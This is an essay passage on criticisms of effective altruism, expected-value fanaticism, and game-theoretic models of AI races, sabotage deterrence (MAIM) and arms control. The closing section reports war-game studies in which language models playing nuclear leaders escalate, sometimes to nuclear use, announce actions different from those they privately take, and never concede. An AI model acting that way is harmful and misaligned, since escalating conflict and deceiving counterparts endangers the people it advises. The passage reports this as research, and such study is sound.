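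Effective altruists took Srinivasan's review well. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called it some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement in some time. Srinivasan had set up a regular donation to one of MacAskill's recommended charities when she was halfway through reading his book.

### Crary on the detached standpoint

Crary thought that Berkey, in his reply, let effective altruists off too easily. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that they are wrong to look for values from a detached point of view, as though anyone could tell how good a situation is without being involved in it. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who studied and taught at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century. In the tradition she takes from them, cruelty and injustice are real features of the world, but only someone with the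 right moral sensitivity can recognize them.

Foot had argued that helping others is one aim within morality and not the standard for all of it. A man who owes $1,000 to a comfortable neighbor could do more for human welfare by spending the money on bed nets, but most of us think he should repay the debt. An effective altruist may agree but add that repaying it leads to a worse outcome in one respect. On Crary's view, if repaying the debt is right, the result is morally best, and there is no further total of good that he has fallen short of.

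Crary's main example was Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates groups that help animals. In 2019 it recommended eight groups that work on farmed animals, six of which mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term improvements than in those of long-term change. Crary thought this disadvantaged other groups, such as vegan organizations that work through churches and local markets in Black neighborhoods.

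Crary's argument is strongest against rankings that mix different kinds of aim. A table of deaths from air pollution may show that one neighborhood suffers more than another, but we need to know the neighborhood's history to decide whether someone owes its residents compensation. Her argument is weaker against a ranking of two malaria charities. She accepts that it is often right to improve other people's welfare, and a donor who has decided to prevent malaria deaths has a good reason to choose the charity that prevents twice as many.

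Effective altruists also complain that their critics offer no other way to set priorities. The New Atlantis reports that the blogger Scott Alexander regularly challenges critics to say how much good they are doing. The challenge does not answer Crary, because an argument can be correct however little the person making it gives. But it is a fair question for anyone who tells donors to stop comparing charities. The New Atlantis suggests paying more attention to what we notice nearby, because we often know more about a family in our neighborhood than a distant philanthropist does. This is useful advice for a volunteer, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose between fighting malaria in Chad and fighting it in Zambia.

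### The charge of technocracy

Critics who call effective altruism technocratic can draw on *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), by the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman. She traces an "economic style of reasoning" from RAND through McNamara's Pentagon to the civilian agencies. Program budgeting was short-lived, but new policy offices and university programs kept teaching officials to compare costs with results. Berman argues that efficiency came to look like a neutral standard and crowded out claims about rights and equality.

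Berman's book is about government, but the QALY connects effective altruists to the same history. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, who helped name it in 1976, had worked for McNamara as a young man. Health economists also adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility. A patient chooses between living with her condition and a treatment that cures her with probability *p* and otherwise kills her. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, a year with the condition counts as 0.6 of a year in full health. This line of descent is documented, although by 2015 the QALY had long been an ordinary part of health economics.

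The political question is whose answers should count. Srinivasan reports that dialysis patients rate a year of their lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis predict 0.39. A cure is therefore worth 0.44 QALYs a year by the patients' figure and 0.61 by the outsiders'. GiveWell has tried to consult the people its grants affect, and paid for a survey that asked people in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes. This is better than guessing, but in Habermas's pragmatistic model people would also discuss the aims with the experts. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), part of the money for the Congo is conditional on the consent of the country's malaria program. Congolese officials can therefore refuse those nets, but they cannot spend the money on schools instead.

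Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, used interviews and documents on tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells) and AI safety to study how effective altruists rank causes. Effective altruists typically score a cause by how important, tractable and neglected it is. Each score requires judgment, although the method looks like a fixed procedure. Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted malaria as neglected, although health experts had coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that got less attention than malaria. Animal Charity Evaluators called its own calculation for one cultured-meat group "too speculative" and recommended the group anyway, which counts against Crary's view that effective altruists back only what they can measure.

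AI safety required even more judgment. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few people qualified to judge it had endorsed it. By 2015 he had decided that no established field had the relevant expertise. The foundation he then led, Open Philanthropy, gave more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023.

Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists often doubted their own figures. One donor to malaria charities said that large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Scientists and company founders working on cultured meat complained about outsiders who justified their spending with a small equation. These findings support the charge that self-appointed experts hold a lot of power, but not the view that effective altruists apply rules without judgment, as the Cold War rationalists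 had hoped to do.

### How much comes from Frankfurt

Srinivasan's review cites Wittgenstein and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but no Frankfurt School author. Crary's 2021 essay mentions the school as further support for her view of social science, with Adorno and Honneth in the notes. Taillandier and colleagues rely on sociologists who study measurement. A piece in The New Atlantis compares moral feelings to market prices.

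The blog essay *Control Group* comes closer, describing effective altruism as instrumental reason and drawing on Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist in the later Frankfurt tradition, and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Émile Torres blamed the environmental crisis on a "Baconian, capitalist view" of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno had also started with Francis Bacon, but many environmentalists blame Bacon, so this is only a resemblance. A forum reply, *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism might be*, objected that Torres was defending a rival morality as far from most people's views as longtermism is, rather than common sense.

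Horkheimer's criticism only partly fits effective altruists. He complained that modern reason could no longer judge ends, but effective altruists constantly argue about ends, including whether animals and future people matter as much as we do. Singer thinks that reason can tell us what is good "from the point of view of the universe", which is closer to the objective reason whose loss Horkheimer regretted. Horkheimer and Adorno's other complaint, that calculation leaves out whatever makes a thing particular, fits much better and is close to what Srinivasan said about the women in the hospital.

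### Pascal's mugging

Some of the strongest criticism of these expected values has come from rationalists and effective altruists. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who asks for $5 and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can name a number of deaths so large that, even multiplied by your small probability that he is telling the truth, it seems to justify paying. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. He was sure that paying was wrong but found it hard to say why.

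In 2011 Karnofsky offered an answer based on Bayes' rule. An extraordinary estimate with little evidence behind it should hardly change our minds, because we already know that most projects do far less good. Suppose charities' benefits average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a benefit of *x* with a standard error also equal to *x*. If the benefits and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is x/(1 + x²). Larger claims then count for less, since a claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 100 becomes 0.01. However, the result depends on assuming a bell curve for benefits, which makes enormous ones almost impossible, although some, such as the eradication of smallpox, have happened.

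Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above any certain one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Suppose you can save one person for certain, or ten people with a probability of 99 percent. The second option seems better. You can then multiply the number by ten again and the probability by 0.99, and so on. After a thousand such steps, you have about 1 chance in 23,000 of saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people, and otherwise you save nobody. If that is worse than saving one person for certain, then either one of the steps made things worse, or a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

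One can accept the expected utility theorem and still reject Bostrom's calculation, because the theorem does not require the utility of saving lives to rise in proportion to their number. For example, suppose the utility of saving *n* lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), which never exceeds 1. Saving a billion people is then worth about 0.09, while a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² is worth only 10⁻²⁰. But with such a ceiling, once we have saved a trillion people, saving another billion adds almost nothing, which also seems wrong.

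Many longtermists reply that they do not need tiny probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, a program that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, without counting anyone in the future. Saving that many people with bed nets would cost about $3.3 billion, at GiveWell's figure for the cost per life saved. This is not a case of Pascal's mugging, but someone still has to show that the program would lower the risk by that much.

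Effective altruists also limit how they use expected values. Open Philanthropy divided its money among several moral outlooks, a policy Karnofsky called worldview diversification, rather than give everything to the cause with the highest expected value. MacAskill and his colleague Benjamin Todd rule out committing fraud or theft for a good cause, as *Control Group* notes. The limits matter because the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement, was convicted of fraud in 2023. The New Atlantis objects that effective altruists have to borrow such limits from other moral traditions. This is true, but it is a problem only for those who claim that maximizing is the whole of ethics.

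The puzzle about tiny probabilities is separate from the charge of technocracy. GiveWell's estimate for bed nets involves no tiny probabilities or vast populations, yet a few people in rich countries still choose the weights. Conversely, a democratic assembly could decide after a full and fair debate to spend its whole budget on a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives, and that decision might be foolish even though it would be legitimate.

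### Crary on longtermism and AI companies

Crary (2026) argued in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, that longtermism now serves the companies building advanced AI by presenting their work as the most important project in history, which makes the harm they do today, such as heavy energy use and the exploitation of workers, look minor. She pointed out that in 2022 Elon Musk had shared Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as "likely the most important paper ever written".

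Crary also challenged the usual history, in which longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Bostrom had published longtermism's central argument before effective altruism existed, and he came to it from transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to transcend the human condition. Crary's account is well supported on this point. She also traces longtermism to transhumanists and utilitarians, not to RAND.

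However, Bostrom's paper is a poor defense of a race to build AI. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Yudkowsky, whom Crary treats as an extreme case, wants governments to stop AI research altogether. Crary can answer that companies may use an argument selectively, as Musk perhaps did, but then the companies are partly at fault.

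The claim that longtermism draws money away from people suffering now also needs qualifying. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid $212 million of the grant for nets in the Congo. It also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it described this as a one-off surge. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided the money and has also funded much of the work on AI safety.

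Crary's objection to private fortunes still applies despite these figures, because one couple's foundation could make the increase and later reverse it. She proposed keeping private money out of politics, journalism and education, and protecting university research that does not depend on abstract, quantitative methods. Her proposals would give the public more say over such spending, but the public would still have to decide how much to spend on bed nets and how much on AI safety.

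## Arms-race models and deterrence in AI policy, 2013 to now

Bostrom's estimates of future lives assume that humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how competition might affect the chance of survival. They modeled several teams racing to build the first such AI, assumed that each team would maximize expected utility, and looked for the Nash equilibrium. Their model therefore builds directly on the game theory of 1944–1950.

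### Why safety loses the race

In the model, each team has a fixed ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much the losers value a rival's working AI depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0 they value it as much as the winner does, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

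Suppose enmity is 1, abilities range evenly from 0 to 2, and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. With two teams, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point from full safety raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it wins only half the time, so its expected loss from the extra risk is also half a point, and it has no reason to cut. With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but each team wins only one time in five, so the expected loss is a fifth of a point. All five keep cutting until their safety is 0.4.

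The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In a race between two teams with abilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows only its own ability. If it also knows its rival's, it chooses only 0.3, because the rival could score 1.2 by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster then rises from 25 to 70 percent.

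However, this is a weak argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need to agree. In their model, halving the enmity between two teams that know everything lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work improves the product, as training on human preferences did for chatbots.

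### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams were racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked when two countries would choose to race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops it either carefully or fast. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. If either goes fast, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

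Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. If both countries are careful, each expects 70. A country that goes fast alone expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − c, or 88 − c. If c is 10, it gets 78 and does better to go fast. Both countries reason this way and end up with 60 each, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is 30, a country that goes fast alone gets only 58, so each will be careful if it expects the other to be. Going fast alone stops being the better choice once c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 18 here.

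Even if c were 3,000, a country would still go fast if it expected its rival to. This follows from the assumption that one fast country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If a second fast country added more than 18 to the loss, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine, so inspections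 could be far from perfect. But the 10 is only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3, the chance would have to be greater than one in two.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' thinking. In its model, the shared catastrophe counts equally against acting and waiting, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The disagreement is over whether one country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If someone will build the same dangerous system anyway, the danger is no reason to let a rival go first. Rapoport's 1964 complaint applies here too, because the theory can't show which set of payoffs is correct.

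Some 2026 arguments for slowing down use this language of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It follows Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubted that the winner would dominate the losers and concluded that racing is in nobody's interest. A negotiator can use such an argument with a government that doesn't trust its rival, but it will persuade that government only if it believes the risk is large.

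An agreement would also need inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation became harder to sustain as the chance of reaching AGI in each round rose, because the countries had less future cooperation to lose.

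The AI race has more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious program might determine the outcome for everyone. An agreement between the United States and China would help only if both governments could control the companies on their territory and keep the necessary chips from everyone else.

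### Szilárd, Ellsberg and mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned fellow effective altruists in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that people can be wrong about whether they have a rival. The physicist Leo Szilárd feared a German atomic bomb, and in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. Germany abandoned a large-scale bomb program in 1942, but the Allies did not learn this until late 1944, and the Manhattan Project continued. In July 1945 Szilárd petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

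Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND when its analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. In August 1961 the head of the Strategic Air Command thought the Soviets had about a thousand intercontinental missiles. A month later, new intelligence from satellite photographs put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield feared that people concerned about AI could make the same mistake and help start a race by persuading governments that they were already in one.

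Szilárd's fear was reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had just discovered nuclear fission. It is also possible to underestimate a rival, and the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 came sooner than most American officials had expected. Both of Belfield's stories suggest that better information can make a race less dangerous, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it often makes the race more dangerous. But even in that model, a leader that learns it is at least 1 ahead takes full precautions.

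### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Others expect fear of a rival's success to restrain both sides. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that no great power would let another build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if that failed, by attacking its data centers. Because every government would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

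Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They name their idea after MAD, mention Herman Kahn and Szilárd in their introduction, and use Rittel's phrase "wicked problems".

The threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country gains little by retaliating after a nuclear attack, which was the problem Schelling worked on, but a country that sabotaged a rival's AI project would stop the thing it fears. Critics have focused on whether that country would know when to act and what would happen next.

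Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has no such obvious event. *Refining MAIM*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and concludes that the proposal in its present form does not meet them.

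The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that the two would watch each other so suspiciously that a misunderstanding could lead to an attack.

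Mazarr's best objection is to the analogy between MAIM and MAD. MAD kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on the threat to strike first. Wohlstetter and Schelling had worried about bombers on exposed bases because an enemy could gain by destroying them first, and MAIM requires data centers to stay similarly exposed.

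Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival, so the useful question is how to make such threats less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested agreeing on an escalation ladder, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. It warned especially about projects that hand AI research over to AI systems, which is a natural red line. But companies can hand over research gradually, so a government would still have to decide how much was too much.

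The reply is strong if governments already think this way, but Mazarr reports that they mostly don't. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. If he is right, an official doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it was supposed to manage. But his own position depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, and he concedes that a single sharp threshold could change governments' minds.

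### RAND's new sponsors

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the projects protected in case the promise fails. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case, which they say was inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than win the race or slow it down.

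Resilience is much closer to Wohlstetter's advice about bombers than MAIM is. It may also make some dangers worse, because a data center that can survive a Chinese attack is harder for anyone to shut down, including its owners if they have lost control of the system running there. Resilience is the better policy if the main danger is war between governments, but that is less clear if the main danger is the AI itself.

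RAND has not settled on one view. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes makes the conflict worse, while adding existential risks that accumulate over time can make cooperation possible.

These papers belong to a program that RAND runs through a dedicated center. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center has also run hundreds of "Day After" games. RAND says that players act as the president's senior security advisers, receive news of a crisis involving AI and recommend a response. The format is closer to the social scientists' political game of 1955 than to SAFE.

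The Air Force used to provide most of RAND's outside funding, but this work has different funders. Income from RAND's operations and gifts paid for the report by Abraham and colleagues, including some gifts made or recommended by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Founders Pledge. All four have close ties to effective altruism. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings, but they may still influence which questions researchers study, as with the Air Force.

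These grants are a documented link between RAND and effective altruism, but they do not show where effective altruists got their ideas, because the people who paid RAND to study AI were already worried about it. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, is another link. He once worked at the institute that published *Racing to the Precipice* and later directed IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament.

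### Language models in nuclear crises

Military and intelligence agencies are also exploring the use of AI for advice, and researchers have used war games to test what language models would recommend. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days, with the same model playing all eight. All five models they tested, which are now far out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

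Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an action and privately chose the one it would take, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, and the opponent could not tell it was accidental.

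The table shows the share of games in which each model reached at least the level named:

| | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war represent only three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the ladder, much as one of Schelling's climbers might slip. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give way. No model ever made a concession, though the options ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

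Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In several of the games with deadlines, it showed restraint for many turns and then escalated sharply near the end. Payne acknowledged that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios.

People seem more cautious than language models. In the Cold War games that Reid Pauly examined, players rarely used nuclear weapons. But Payne started his models in severe crises and declared a winner in every game, so a model that gave up territory to avoid a war would have lost. A study by Max Lamparth and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because they gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more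 aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in how the scenario was described.

Payne's results are therefore better evidence of how these models play a competitive game than of what they would advise a president to do. A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), also covers nonproliferation and arms control, where a model has goals other than beating its opponent.
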